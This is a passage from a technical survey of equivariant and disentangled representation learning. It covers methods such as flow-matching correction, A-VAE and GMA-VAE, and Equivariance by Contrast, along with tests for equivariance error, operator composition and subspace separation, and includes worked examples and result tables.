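They offer several explanations, including occlusion and a conflict between the two losses. Occlusion is the better explanation, because hidden parts rule out exact equivariance for any encoder that keeps all the information in an image. They illustrate the conflict with a uniform ball, which looks the same from every side, so reconstruction favours a single code while equivariance supposedly requires a different code for each view. But the losses don't conflict in this example, because a code whose rotating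 blocks are all zero satisfies both.

Their remedy is a second network that moves ρ(g)f(x) towards f(g·x). It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation, and works as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder, and for each triple compute the start z₀ = ρ(g)f(x) and the target z₁ = f(g·x).
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between them, z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, and train the new network to output the direction z₁ − z₀ from z_t and t.
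3. To correct a new code, start at ρ(g)f(x) and follow the network's directions in ten small steps.
4. Train the decoder a little longer on the corrected codes.

The start and the target always come from the same object. Otherwise, the network might learn to turn a rotated sofa into a rotated chair. The reductions in mean error were:

| Test images | Distance between codes | Angle error | Image error |
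|---|---|---|---|
| Household products, new views | 74% | 87% | 15% |
| Furniture models, new objects | 43% | 75% | 6% |
| Photographed toys, new objects | 39% | 70% | 4% |
| Shiny models, new objects | 21% | 68% | 16% |
| Rotated digits | 5% | 6% | 19% |

The angle error here is 1 minus a cosine. For the shiny models it fell from 0.086 to 0.027, or from about 24° to about 13°. The correction therefore improves the codes considerably and the images much less. On the digits, the codes hardly improved but the image error fell by 19%, so something other than alignment probably accounts for that gain, perhaps the decoder's extra training.

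The correction cannot fully fix an encoder that gives x and y the same code but g·x and g·y different codes. Such an encoder violates the fibre condition, so no function of the code can reach both targets. Kim and colleagues chose flow matching partly because one starting code may have several targets, but their trained flow is deterministic, so it takes each starting code to a single end point.

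The method also leaves the encoder unchanged. The corrected latent operator applies ρ(g) and then the flow, so it is no longer linear, and two corrected rotations in a row may not equal one corrected rotation by the total angle. The method therefore suits systems that need accurate predictions of single transformations better than systems that rely on the group law.

### Signs of failure

Good reconstruction doesn't establish equivariance, because an autoencoder can reproduce both x and g·x perfectly without its codes following ρ. Kouzelis and colleagues found that SD-VAE reconstructed shrunken and rotated images accurately but produced badly degraded ones when they shrank or rotated the codes instead. A test of equivariance should compare d(ρ(g)f(x)) with g·x for many different g, since the identity alone doesn't test ρ. An error that is the same for every g can still be large. Wang built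 a model that was equivariant by design, and its prediction error was equal at every orientation, but in one three-dimensional test that error was 0.43 on a scale where 1 means predicting no change.

A latent action with the wrong order causes a different problem. Suppose an image returns to its starting pose after ten steps, but the latent action returns to the identity after N steps. Exact equivariance then requires ρ(1)¹⁰f(x) = f(x), and ρ(1)ᴺ is the identity, so the code must repeat after gcd(10, N) steps. With N = 9, every pose has the same code. With N = 12, there are only two codes, one for even steps and one for odd steps. With N = 20, all ten poses can have different codes. In training, the rotating coordinates may shrink towards zero, or the error may concentrate in the steps that complete the cycle.

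If the training data cover only part of the cycle, the error may not show up. Dinh and Deny's rotations covered five neighbouring angles out of ten, and a flexible enough encoder could fit those with a latent cycle of nine or twelve. Their learned operator avoided the problem because 70 is a multiple of both 10 and 14. For a transformation with a cycle of 12, the same penalty would have favoured operators that allow only gcd(12, 70) = 2 different codes, so 70 is not safe for every shorter cycle.

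Finally, some of the measured error may come from interpolation instead of the encoder. Rotating pixels by 36° is only approximate, so the target g·x is itself slightly wrong, and rotating a grid of latent features by 36° adds further error. One can estimate the error from the data by applying g and then g⁻¹ to the images, without an encoder, and measuring how much they change. Another option is to test transformations that need no interpolation, such as quarter turns, which only rearrange the cells of a square grid. The rotations in Kouzelis and colleagues' results are quarter turns, so their remaining error of 0.49 comes from the model. Part of the 0.15 for scaling could come from interpolation.

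## Learning the latent action together with the encoder

Fixing the latent action in advance works only when someone can choose its matrices. A robot can photograph a scene before and after sending a command to one of its motors, but its designer may not know how the command changes the scene or combines with other commands. Training must then determine both the matrices and the encoder. How much it can determine depends on whether the data are single images, images linked by labeled actions, or pairs of images linked by an unlabeled action.

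### Images without transitions

*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that single images are not enough to determine the latent action. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and one action changes its colour. In one world, the action turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In another, it cycles through the colours in the reverse order. The two worlds have the same states and the same group, C3, and they can produce the same collection of images. A latent action that is right for one world is wrong for the other, so no method can choose between them from the images alone.

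With three colours, the encoder is still usable despite the mistake, because turning the colour hand by −120° instead of 120° corrects it. With five colours, the encoder can be wrong too. An action can cycle through five colours in 24 orders. If the encoder places the colours at 72° intervals around the clock, the latent action is linear for only four of those orders, the ones where every step turns the hand by the same angle. In the other 20, some steps turn the hand further than others, and no single matrix can produce them all.

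An encoder can get some idea of which states are neighbours from how similar their images are. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, tested how much encoders rely on this similarity. They trained two variational autoencoders on single images of a ball on a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap round. Both laid out the positions roughly as a grid but missed the wrap. The researchers then replaced each image with a list of 100 numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the ball's position, so that any two inputs were equally different. The autoencoders found no structure in these inputs. A model trained on transitions recovered the grid and its wrap from both the images and the lists.

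Methods that use only images therefore need an extra assumption. Dang-Nhu and colleagues list three. One assumes that the true distances between states are known, another that the number of steps in each cycle is known, and the third, the Commutative Lie Group VAE (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021), that all the transformations commute. Commutativity excludes rotations in space, but it doesn't settle the question about colours, because the group commutes in both worlds. Knowing that the cycle has three steps doesn't settle it either. These assumptions reduce the number of candidate codes, but choosing among the rest still requires another criterion, such as the similarity of the images.

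### Named actions

In the simplest kind of transition, the action is only a name, such as "button 3", and the data show what it does.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a model of this kind, Forward-VAE, on a disc that moves left, right, up or down on a grid that wraps round. They gave each action a 4 by 4 matrix and fixed most of its entries, so that horizontal moves could change only the first two latent coordinates and vertical moves only the last two. Training determined the remaining 2 by 2 block. The loss was the variational autoencoder loss plus the latent loss from the previous section. The learned blocks were very close to rotations, with a mean squared difference of about 0.0001.

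This design requires knowing which actions belong together and how many coordinates each set needs. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tried learning all 16 entries of each matrix. The latent action was still linear and still predicted the moves, but changing one latent coordinate no longer moved the disc along one axis. They concluded that the code was entangled, and that with this architecture they had to build in the separation. Later methods have tried to obtain the separation without knowing the sets or their coordinate counts in advance.

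### Rotating as few dimensions as possible

Quessard and colleagues restricted the matrices to rotations of an n-dimensional latent space and let training choose which dimensions each action rotates. Any such rotation is a product of simple rotations, one in the plane of each pair of coordinates:

A = R₁₂(θ₁₂) R₁₃(θ₁₃) … Rₙ₋₁,ₙ(θₙ₋₁,ₙ).

Four latent dimensions form six pairs, so each action has six learnable angles. The encoder scales each code to length 1. During training, the model encodes one image, applies the matrices for the next few actions in turn, and decodes the result after each step. The loss compares each decoded image with the real image for that step and does not compare codes.

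A penalty on the angles encourages disentanglement. For each action, it adds up the squares of all the angles except the largest, so it is zero when every action rotates only one plane.

On the 10 by 10 grid, the model trained with this penalty learned to rotate one plane by 36° for each vertical step and a separate plane by 36° for each horizontal step. The penalty fell to 0.00012, compared with 0.32 for a model trained without it. Extra latent dimensions made no difference because the model didn't use them.

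Quessard and colleagues also used images of a computer-drawn teapot that turned by 72° about any of three axes, in front of a background that cycled through five colours. From 1,000 random actions, the model learned to represent all the rotations in three dimensions and the colours in two others. No finer separation is possible, because rotations about different axes can't each act on a separate subspace. In another experiment, a ball moved over a sphere through continuous angles. A small network replaced the table of angles for each action, and learned to rotate one latent plane for each axis.

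The penalty counts planes but doesn't detect when two kinds of action use the same plane. On a grid of two columns and three rows that wraps round, for example, the model can turn a single clock hand by 180° for a horizontal step and by 120° for a vertical one. This gives the entangled code for C2 × C3 from an earlier section. The decoder can still reconstruct every image, and the penalty is zero. The same shortcut is available whenever two cycles have lengths with no common factor, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues found codes of this type when they ran the method.

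Rotation matrices also need more dimensions than necessary to represent some groups. Flipping the sign of one coordinate is enough to represent swapping two objects, but no rotation can flip a single coordinate and leave the rest unchanged, so the method needs two coordinates. The number of angles per action grows with the square of the number of latent dimensions, which Quessard and colleagues expect to become a bottleneck in larger models.

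### Predicting several steps ahead

*Homomorphism Autoencoder* (Keurti, Pan and colleagues, 2023) allowed a wider range of matrices. Its agent makes small random movements instead of choosing from a short list of named actions. It receives a signal for each movement, like the copy of a motor command that an animal's brain sends to its sensory areas. In the experiments, a fixed random neural network turned each movement into its signal. Different movements always had different signals, but the agent didn't know how the signals related to the movements. The agent could also move along several factors of the group at once.

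A trained network turns each signal into a square matrix B, and the latent operator is the matrix exponential

exp(B) = I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …

The exponential always has an inverse, exp(−B), so every operator is invertible, but nothing else about the network forces the operators to obey the group law.

Keurti and colleagues encourage this by training on two steps at once. If action g takes image x₀ to x₁, and action k takes x₁ to x₂, the latent part of the loss is

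‖f(x₁) − A_g f(x₀)‖² + ‖f(x₂) − A_k A_g f(x₀)‖².

A second part decodes the same predictions and compares them with the real images. The paper proves that one-step latent prediction can give a trivial latent action when the matrices are free, which is the collapse described in the previous section. Its main theorem supports two-step latent prediction together with reconstruction, for compact groups that act linearly in some suitable space.

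The decoder probably does more of the work in this theorem than the second step. If the one-step loss is exactly zero for every image and action, then

f(kg·x) = A_k f(g·x) = A_k A_g f(x),

so the two-step loss is zero as well. The second step matters while training is still imperfect, because it makes errors that accumulate more expensive. Suppose that a matrix turns a clock hand by the right angle but also lengthens it by 5%. After one step the squared error is 0.0025, and after two it is 0.0105, about four times as large. After ten steps the hand would be 63% too long. A loss on longer sequences therefore pushes the matrices towards a latent action that stays accurate when repeated.

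### Sorting the actions into factors

Dang-Nhu and colleagues first learn a code that may be entangled. They then use the matrices that act on this code to work out which actions belong to the same factor of the group, and train a second model that keeps the factors separate. Their method doesn't require the designer to specify the blocks, and it isn't restricted to rotations.

The first model is called A-VAE, for action-based variational autoencoder. Every available action has its own square matrix, and training is free to choose all its entries. For a transition from x to x′, the loss is

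‖x′ − d(f(x′) + noise)‖² + λ‖A_g f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

averaged over the noise. The first term is reconstruction and the second is the latent loss with weight λ. The noise has a fixed size, 0.1 in each coordinate, which gives the codes a scale. If the encoder shrank its codes, the noise would blur them into one another and the decoder could no longer tell them apart. Ordinary variational autoencoders pull every code towards zero and so have to trade this off against reconstruction. Here the two terms can both approach their minimum.

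The second stage relies on a fact about direct products. If two actions belong to the same factor, combining one with repeats of an available action can often produce the other. For example, one step left and two steps right make one step right, so "left" and "right" are linked. "Right" and "up" cannot be linked this way. If right = uᵐ·up for some available action u, then uᵐ would be a step right and a step down, which changes both factors, but repeating an available action changes only one.

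The distance between actions g and k measures how nearly the learned matrices satisfy such a link. It is the smallest value, over all available actions u and all m from 1 to M, of the average over images of

‖A_g f(x) − A_uᵐ A_k f(x)‖,

or of the same expression with g and k exchanged or the matrices multiplied in the other order. Averaging over codes is necessary because the data don't constrain the matrices outside the space that the codes span.

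With exact clock-hand matrices for the disc on a 5 by 5 grid and M = 2, the distance between "left" and "right" is 0. The distance between "right" and "up" is 1.18, which is how far the tip of a hand moves when it turns by 72°. The algorithm starts with each action in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all remaining distances exceed a threshold.

The method assumes that each state has its own image, that each available action changes only one factor, and that any two actions in the same factor are linked as just described. The last assumption holds with M = 2 whenever each factor's actions consist of either one action and its inverse or the whole factor.

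The assumption about links also determines how the algorithm handles the earlier example of a ring of six cells, on which an agent can move two or three steps. Repeating either move never links it to the other, so the algorithm places the two moves in separate factors and treats the ring as a 2 by 3 grid.

The first theorem says that, under these assumptions, some threshold separates the factors correctly at some point in training. It also requires a finite number of states, data that contain every possible transition, and a loss that approaches its minimum. The proof compares two quantities:

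1. Let ε be the largest one-step error in the latent space and r the largest factor by which any of the matrices can stretch a vector. If g and k are linked, the two sides of the link predict the code of the same state, so their distance is at most η = ε(2 + r + r² + … + rᴹ).
2. If they belong to different factors, the two sides predict different states. Let δ be the smallest distance between the codes of two states. The distance between the actions is then at least δ − η.
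3. As training proceeds, ε and therefore η approach zero, while the noise forces the decoder's codes, and so δ, further apart. Once δ is more than 2η, the threshold η separates the factors.

In practice, Dang-Nhu and colleagues used the noise level, 0.1, as the threshold because it worked better than η. The theorem therefore explains why the method can succeed but doesn't guarantee their experimental results.

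**Masked matrices.** The third stage trains a new model, GMA-VAE (group-masked action-based VAE), in which each latent coordinate belongs to one factor. An action may change only the coordinates of its own factor. If the first two of four coordinates belong to the horizontal moves, for instance, the matrix for a step right has the form

```
a  b  0  0
c  d  0  0
0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1
```

with a, b, c and d learned. Forward-VAE had the same form, but here training also decides which coordinates go to which factor. It starts with fractional assignments and gradually makes them all-or-nothing. Simply penalising fractional assignments failed, because the model settled on a random assignment before it had learned anything about the images.

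A second theorem is that any encoder that reaches the minimum of this loss is linearly disentangled. The theorem assumes that each state has its own image, each action changes only one factor, the group is finite, and the data include every transition. It covers only the transformations that the available actions can generate.

### How well the factors separate

The main clustering experiments used four small worlds. Two showed a disc that could move on a 5 by 5 grid and change colour, either by cycling its red, green and blue values or by putting them in any order. The other two used photographs of two or three household objects side by side, and the objects could turn individually or change places. The algorithm found the correct factors in 100% of runs.

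Dang-Nhu and colleagues then made the task harder by using less regular sets of actions, up to four objects, and data that included only some of the actions from each state. The algorithm still found the correct factors whenever the data included at least two actions per state. When they varied the training settings more widely, a few models predicted well but produced a wrong grouping, so they recommend training several models and using the grouping that most of the best predictors produced.

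The next table gives independence scores for the resulting codes, averaged over five runs. A perfect score is 1, and untrained networks scored between 0.51 and 0.65. The next section defines the score.

| Images | β-VAE, single images only | Quessard and colleagues | LSBD-VAE, matrices given | A-VAE | GMA-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, colours in a cycle | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
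| Disc, colours in any order | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Three objects | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Rendered rooms | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

GMA-VAE matched Tonnaer and colleagues' LSBD-VAE, although LSBD-VAE received the correct matrices in advance. A-VAE learned an accurate linear latent action but scored 0.10 to 0.21 below GMA-VAE. On three objects, it also scored slightly below the model trained on single images.

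The clustering stage needs a finite list of actions, so it doesn't work for continuous groups. The masked model still works if the designer supplies the factors. On photographs of a robot arm that turns about two axes, GMA-VAE had an average independence score of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for Quessard and colleagues' method and 0.71 for the Homomorphism Autoencoder. The order was reversed for prediction, with average error lowest for the Homomorphism Autoencoder (0.0005) and highest for GMA-VAE (0.0016). A model can therefore predict single steps well without separating the factors.

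The most restrictive assumption is that each action changes only one factor. If the disc could also move diagonally, one step right would equal a diagonal step followed by a step down. "Right" and "down" would then have distance zero, and the grouping would fail. An agent that could only move diagonally would meet the assumption, but for a different decomposition. On the 5 by 5 grid, it would learn the sum-and-difference code, which would count as disentangled for its actions. The method finds the factors that the agent's actions change separately, which may not be the ones a person would choose.

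Other methods depend on the same assumption implicitly. When Dang-Nhu and colleagues let each action change two factors of the two-object world, the score of Quessard and colleagues' method fell from 0.94 to 0.83, and with three factors it fell to 0.74. A version of LSBD-VAE that learns its matrices scored 0.99 originally, 0.84 with two factors and 0.69 with three.

### Long sequences and unseen transitions

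Disentanglement might also make predictions more reliable. To test this, Dang-Nhu and colleagues encoded one image of the objects, applied the matrices for sequences of up to 10,000 actions, and decoded the result. LSBD-VAE's error stayed the same at every sequence length because its matrices obey the group law exactly. Models that had learned separate factors predicted well over much longer sequences than entangled ones. A-VAE's codes eventually grew too large for the computer to represent.

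In one run of Quessard and colleagues' method, the angle for swapping the two objects was slightly wrong, so the error grew with each swap. After enough swaps, the accumulated error reached a full turn, and the predictions briefly became accurate again.

The comparison between A-VAE and GMA-VAE doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement. A-VAE had 13 latent dimensions and unrestricted matrices, while the two-object world needs only five dimensions when the matrices are masked. The runs of Quessard and colleagues' method provide a fairer comparison because they all used the same kind of matrix, but only some became disentangled. The entangled runs again lost accuracy sooner. Quessard and colleagues had found the same pattern on a 5 by 5 grid, over 20 runs with their penalty and 20 without it. A likely reason is that rotations in separate planes commute exactly, even when their angles are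 slightly wrong.

The clearest benefit appeared on transitions missing from the training data. In this test the training data included turns of an object only while it was the rightmost one. The models then had to predict turns of objects in other places:

| Model | Two objects, seen | Two objects, unseen | Three objects, seen | Three objects, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMA-VAE | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
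| A-VAE | 0.00007 | 0.05 | 0.00029 | 0.05 |
| Quessard and colleagues, disentangled runs | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | none | none |
| Quessard and colleagues, entangled runs | 0.00006 | 0.02 | 0.00025 | 0.01 |

A-VAE's error on two objects was about 750 times as large for unseen transitions as for seen ones. During training, its matrix for rotating an object had acted only on codes of scenes with that object on the right, so its effect on other codes was largely arbitrary. GMA-VAE encodes an object's angle and position in separate coordinates, and its rotation matrix can't depend on the position.

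The gap depends on which transitions are missing. When the researchers instead left out a random half of the actions from each state, A-VAE predicted the missing transitions as accurately as the others for two objects, with an error of 0.00008. For three objects, its error roughly tripled, from 0.00029 to 0.00087.

These worlds are very small. The two-object world has 70 states (two arrangements, seven angles for one object and five for the other), and the three-object world has 450. Dang-Nhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method in realistic settings that break its assumptions.

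### Pairs that share a hidden action

Sometimes the actions are unlabeled. For example, a biologist might photograph many cells before and after the same treatment without knowing what the treatment does to them. *Equivariance by Contrast* uses data of this kind, grouped into batches of pairs where the same unknown action links every pair in a batch.

The method has no table of matrices. It calculates a matrix for each batch from the codes themselves. Let the rows of X be the codes of the images before the action and the rows of X′ the codes after it. The matrix is the one that best maps the first set to the second,

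R̂ = the matrix R that minimises ‖X′ − XRᵀ‖²,

which is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution R̂ᵀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX′. For example, suppose that one pair of codes goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The best matrix is then an anticlockwise quarter turn.

Training tests this matrix on a pair (x, x′) that played no part in the calculation. If the new image has the code (2, 1), the quarter turn predicts (−1, 2) for its partner. The model has to pick x′ out of a large set S, which also contains thousands of wrong images, and it gives x′ the probability

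exp(−‖R̂f(x) − f(x′)‖²) / Σ exp(−‖R̂f(x) − f(s)‖²),

where the sum runs over every image s in S. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. To reserve some coordinates for content, the designer can restrict R̂ to matrices that leave those coordinates unchanged.

### What the data can determine

A model is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from some stated freedom. *Equivariance by Contrast* has a theorem of this kind. It assumes that each image comes from a vector t of true latent values through an unknown injective function, and that each action multiplies t by a matrix R(g). If the data are varied enough and the model assigns the same probabilities as a model that used the true values, then for some invertible matrix L

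f(x) = Lt and R̂ = L R(g) L⁻¹.

The proof has three main steps:

1. The logarithms of two candidates' probabilities differ by an amount that depends linearly on the predicted code. Equating these differences for the two models, with enough varied candidates, shows that f(x) = Lt + b for some fixed vector b.
2. R̂ multiplies the code and adds nothing to it, so R̂ must leave b unchanged for every action. If the actions leave no direction fixed, b is zero.
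3. Equivariance now says that R̂Lt = L R(g)t for every t, which gives R̂ = L R(g) L⁻¹.

The freedom in L has a direct consequence for disentanglement. If every R(g) maps some subspace to itself, then every L R(g) L⁻¹ maps the transformed subspace to itself, so the separate subspaces survive. The coordinate axes don't. Suppose that the first of two actions reverses the first true value and the second reverses the second. If L adds the second value to the first, the two learned matrices are

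```
first action:  -1  2      second action:  1  -2
                0  1                      0  -1
```

Both actions now change the first coordinate. But the first action reverses the direction (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, while the second reverses (1, 1) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. The code is still linearly disentangled under Higgins and colleagues' definition, which does not require the subspaces to line up with the coordinate axes, but it would fail a test that checks one coordinate at a time.

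The same may be true of the code that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues learned with unrestricted matrices. They judged it by changing one coordinate at a time, which can't distinguish an entangled code from a disentangled one whose subspaces don't line up with the coordinate axes. Finding the space spanned by the vectors A_g z − z, for all actions g in one factor, would have settled the question.

The theorem assumes that the model gives each wrong answer, as well as the right one, its true probability. This is a strong assumption, because the training data contain only right answers and don't enforce it. For example, an earlier section showed that on a ring of five positions, clock hands at frequency 1 and frequency 2 give different linear actions, which no matrix L can turn into each other. If the wrong candidates are equally likely, the contrastive loss is the same for both frequencies. In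 each case the four wrong codes lie at distances of 1.18, 1.18, 1.90 and 1.90 from the correct one, though they belong to different positions. The theorem excludes frequency 2 only through its assumption about the wrong answers.

### Results with hidden actions

The first experiments in *Equivariance by Contrast* used artificial data that met the theorem's assumptions. A random neural network turned three true latent values and a content vector into 50 numbers, and the hidden actions were rotations, rotations with reflections, or general invertible matrices. A further experiment used small pictures of 18 combinations of shape and size, which could turn to 40 angles and shift to 32 by 32 positions:

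| Data | True latent values recovered | Action recovered | Content identified | Content identified by invariant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Rotations and reflections | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| General invertible matrices | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Pictures | unknown | 99.9% | 74.0% | 99.97% |

The first two columns of numbers give the share of variance explained, except for the pictures, where 99.9% is how often the correct picture was among the five closest to the prediction out of 20,000. An encoder trained for invariance recovered essentially none of the action on any data set.

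The experiments on pictures showed a trade-off that didn't appear with the artificial data. The model predicted transformations almost perfectly but identified the content much less reliably than a model trained for invariance. As the number of shapes and sizes increased, its accuracy on content fell from about 80% to 20%. The paper suggests that the network has to learn something like a standard version of each shape before it can measure pose, which may be harder than telling the shapes apart.

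Estimating the matrix also takes more pairs in practice than in theory. For three latent values, the theorem requires four pairs per action, but training with exactly four usually failed and recovered only about 6% of the variance in the true values. With six pairs, it recovered more than 99%, though the estimated actions were still less accurate for general matrices, at 93%. Twelve pairs were enough for all three groups. With nine latent values, the method failed to recover general invertible matrices.

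*Equivariance by Contrast* compares its design with those of two related methods that use the same kind of data, but it doesn't report a direct experimental comparison with either. CARE also trains an encoder without a decoder, but it allows only orthogonal matrices, so it can't represent an action that stretches the codes. It applies its invariance and equivariance losses to the whole code and balances them with a weight. Koyama and colleagues' Neural Fourier Transform needs a decoder. It allows general matrices and also estimates them by least squares, from sequences that repeat one hidden action. After training, it looks for a change of coordinates that makes all the matrices block diagonal at once, which is a way to find the separate subspaces that L has slanted.

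The paper includes a test on real brain recordings from three rats running along a 1.6-metre track. The researchers grouped pairs of moments by how far the rat had moved between them, then fitted a matrix to movements of 5 cm. On the training data, applying this matrix ten times predicted the codes 50 cm further on with most of the accuracy it had at 5 cm. The matrices didn't reliably generalise to held-out recordings, possibly because there was too little data. When the researchers shuffled the position labels, which made the grouping meaningless, the codes of the training data still fell into an orderly linear arrangement, but those of the held-out data did not.

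## Testing whether an encoder is equivariant and whether it is disentangled

A poorly chosen test can give an encoder a good score for the wrong reason. For example, a constant code has no equivariance error, and an operator that is accurate for one step can be useless after a hundred. The tests below run in a fixed order because a pass at one stage means little if the encoder failed an earlier one:

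1. The code keeps the information that later tasks need.
2. The equivariance error is small compared with the distance that the codes move.
3. The latent operators combine in the same way as the transformations.
4. These results hold for new inputs, larger transformations and new combinations.
5. Each factor of the group changes only its own subspace.

A designer who wants equivariance without disentanglement can stop after the fourth test.

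### Information in the code

If the model has a decoder, comparing d(f(x)) with x shows what the code has lost. Otherwise, a small predictor can be trained on the codes afterwards. When the true factor values t are known, as they are for rendered images, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ‖t − Lf(x)‖² / Σ‖t − t̄‖²,

where t̄ is the average of t and L is the best linear map from codes to factors, fitted on separate data. A perfect code scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For an angle, t should be its cosine and sine, because the angle itself is not a linear function of a clock hand.

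A high R² doesn't prove that the network learned the information in training, so the test needs a comparison with the same network given random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) predicted the positions of objects in two artificial worlds from the codes of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.66 for the random one once the fit was tuned for it. The gap was much wider for the positions of animals, where the trained network scored at least 0.76 and the random one at most 0.31 in an untuned fit.

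### The error and its scale

The section on training introduced a ratio that compares the equivariance error with the distance the codes move:

E(g) = Σ‖f(g·x) − ρ(g)f(x)‖² / Σ‖f(g·x) − f(x)‖².

Suppose an encoder places the four quarter turns of an object on the unit circle at 0°, 88°, 180° and 272°, and ρ rotates a code by 90° for each turn. ρ rotates the code at 0° to 90°, but the encoder gives 88°. It rotates the code at 88° to 178°, but the encoder gives 180°. The other two predictions are also off by 2°. Each error is a chord of length 2 sin 1°, or about 0.035. A quarter turn moves the codes by about 1.41, so the error is 2.5% of the movement, and E is 0.0006.

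An encoder that ignores pose and gives all four turns the code (0, 0) has a raw error of zero, which is lower than 0.035, but its E is 0/0, which is undefined. If the codes differ by a little random noise around zero, E is about 1, which is no better than leaving the code unchanged.

Dividing a model's error by the scale of its codes can greatly change how it ranks against other models. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, fitted rotations to the codes of seven models trained on a disc that moves round a grid. FactorVAE had the largest raw error, 1.29, but the second smallest, 0.16, when the error was divided by the average distance between its codes.

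The scale used to normalize the error matters too. If most of the variation in the codes comes from content, dividing the error by the total variance makes almost any operator look good. For example, suppose the content coordinates have a total variance of 100 and the pose is a vector of length 1 in the plane. An operator that leaves the code unchanged when the pose makes a quarter turn still has an R² of 0.98.

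Dividing by the length of the encoder's output is also risky. The local equivariance error measures how fast the output departs from what an assumed latent action would give as the input starts to rotate, divided by the output's length. When Schlesinger and colleagues tried it on networks for point clouds, a network that was equivariant by construction got the worst score (1.00) and an untrained network got the best (0.25). The equivariant network scored badly because the assumed latent action was the wrong one for it, and the untrained network scored well because its output hardly depended on its input.

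### Operators that drift

If an exact latent action exists, it composes automatically, as an earlier section showed. The matrices that someone fits or trains may not. Their failure to compose can be measured by

C(g, k) = Σ‖ρ(g)ρ(k)f(x) − ρ(gk)f(x)‖² / Σ‖f(gk·x) − f(x)‖².

For a cyclic group of N steps, where g is one step, a simpler check is that the matrix ρ(g)ᴺ − I should be zero, at least on the codes.

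Suppose the codes are exactly at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, but the learned operator turns them by 91°. Its one-step error is half that of the encoder in the previous example. The table compares the two when the operator is applied repeatedly:

| Quarter turns | Uneven codes, 90° operator | Exact codes, 91° operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0 or 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.35 |
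| 90 | 0 or 0.070 | 1.41 |

The uneven codes never cause an error above 0.070, because applying the operator four times returns a code exactly to its starting point. The 91° operator drifts by another degree with each use, so it is off by 90° after 90 uses and briefly correct again after 360.

The check on ρ(g)ᴺ detects this without long sequences of images. Four turns of 91° make 364°, so ρ(g)⁴ is a rotation by 4° instead of the identity, and (ρ(g)⁴ − I)z has length 0.070 for every code z of length 1. The eigenvalues of ρ(g), which should have absolute value 1 and angles that are multiples of 360°/N, show what kind of error it is. A wrong angle makes predictions drift, and a wrong absolute value makes them grow or shrink.

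Other groups have their own equations to check. For the symmetries of a square, with r a quarter turn and s a flip, the matrices must satisfy ρ(r)⁴ = I, ρ(s)² = I and ρ(s)ρ(r)ρ(s) = ρ(r)⁻¹. These three equations are enough because they determine every other product in the group.

Composition can't replace the test of equivariance. The identity matrix composes perfectly, and so does a rotation at the wrong frequency.

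### New inputs, amounts and combinations

A low error on the training data may only show that the network has memorised them. At least three tests are useful: the same transformations on new objects, larger transformations than any in training, and new combinations of transformations seen in training. The results should be reported separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one test.

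Tests on combinations date back to at least 2015, when *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* trained an encoder on pairs of images linked by simple camera movements, such as up or right, and also tested it on "up and right" together. Its score divided each error by the distance the code moved, then averaged the ratios. This average can be unstable, because an input whose code hardly moves can dominate it. It is safer to sum the errors and the distances separately, then divide.

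When the model estimates its matrices from the data, it should also be tested on different pairs from those used for the estimate. *Equivariance by Contrast* does this with two measures. The first, which can be used when the true latent values t and matrices R(g) are known, is the R² between LR̂f(x) and R(g)t, where R̂ is the estimated matrix and L is the best linear map from codes to true values.

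The second measure, retrieval, doesn't require true values. The model predicts the code R̂f(x) of the transformed image, and the score is how often the right image is among the K nearest to that prediction, out of 20,000 candidates. Retrieval can also help in choosing the size of the latent space. On artificial data with three true dimensions, the score for K = 1 was highest when the latent space had three dimensions.

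Retrieval scores depend on the candidates. With K = 5, random guessing succeeds 0.025% of the time. A code that recorded only which of the 18 combinations of shape and size a picture shows would succeed about 0.45% of the time, and the encoder trained for invariance scored about the same, 0.36%. Errors too small to change the nearest neighbour also don't lower the score, so the uneven four-turn code would score 100%.

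### Separate subspaces

In a disentangled code, the changes from different factors add up. For g in one factor and k in another, the codes must therefore satisfy

f(gk·x) − f(g·x) − f(k·x) + f(x) = 0.

This test needs four images and no latent matrices. When the latent action is linear, the left-hand side equals (A_g − I)(A_k − I)f(x), so by the condition in the section on disentanglement, the test is exact on the space that the codes span. When the action isn't linear, passing is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. For example, the one-dimensional code x + 10y has a different value at every position on the 5 by 5 grid and passes the test, but one dimension can't contain two separate subspaces.

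The clock-hand code gives zero for a step right and a step up. The sum-and-difference code is just as equivariant, but it gives a vector of length 1.95, which is more than the distance either step moves the code (1.66).

### The LSBD score

Tonnaer and colleagues combine equivariance and separation in one number, named after linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD). Zero is perfect. The data must contain every combination of known values of the factors, and the practical version assumes that each factor is a rotation. It works as follows:

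1. Take one factor, say the column of the disc. From each code, subtract the average code over all columns, keeping the other factors fixed. This removes everything that the column doesn't change.
2. Find the plane in which the remaining codes vary most, using principal component analysis, and project the codes onto it.
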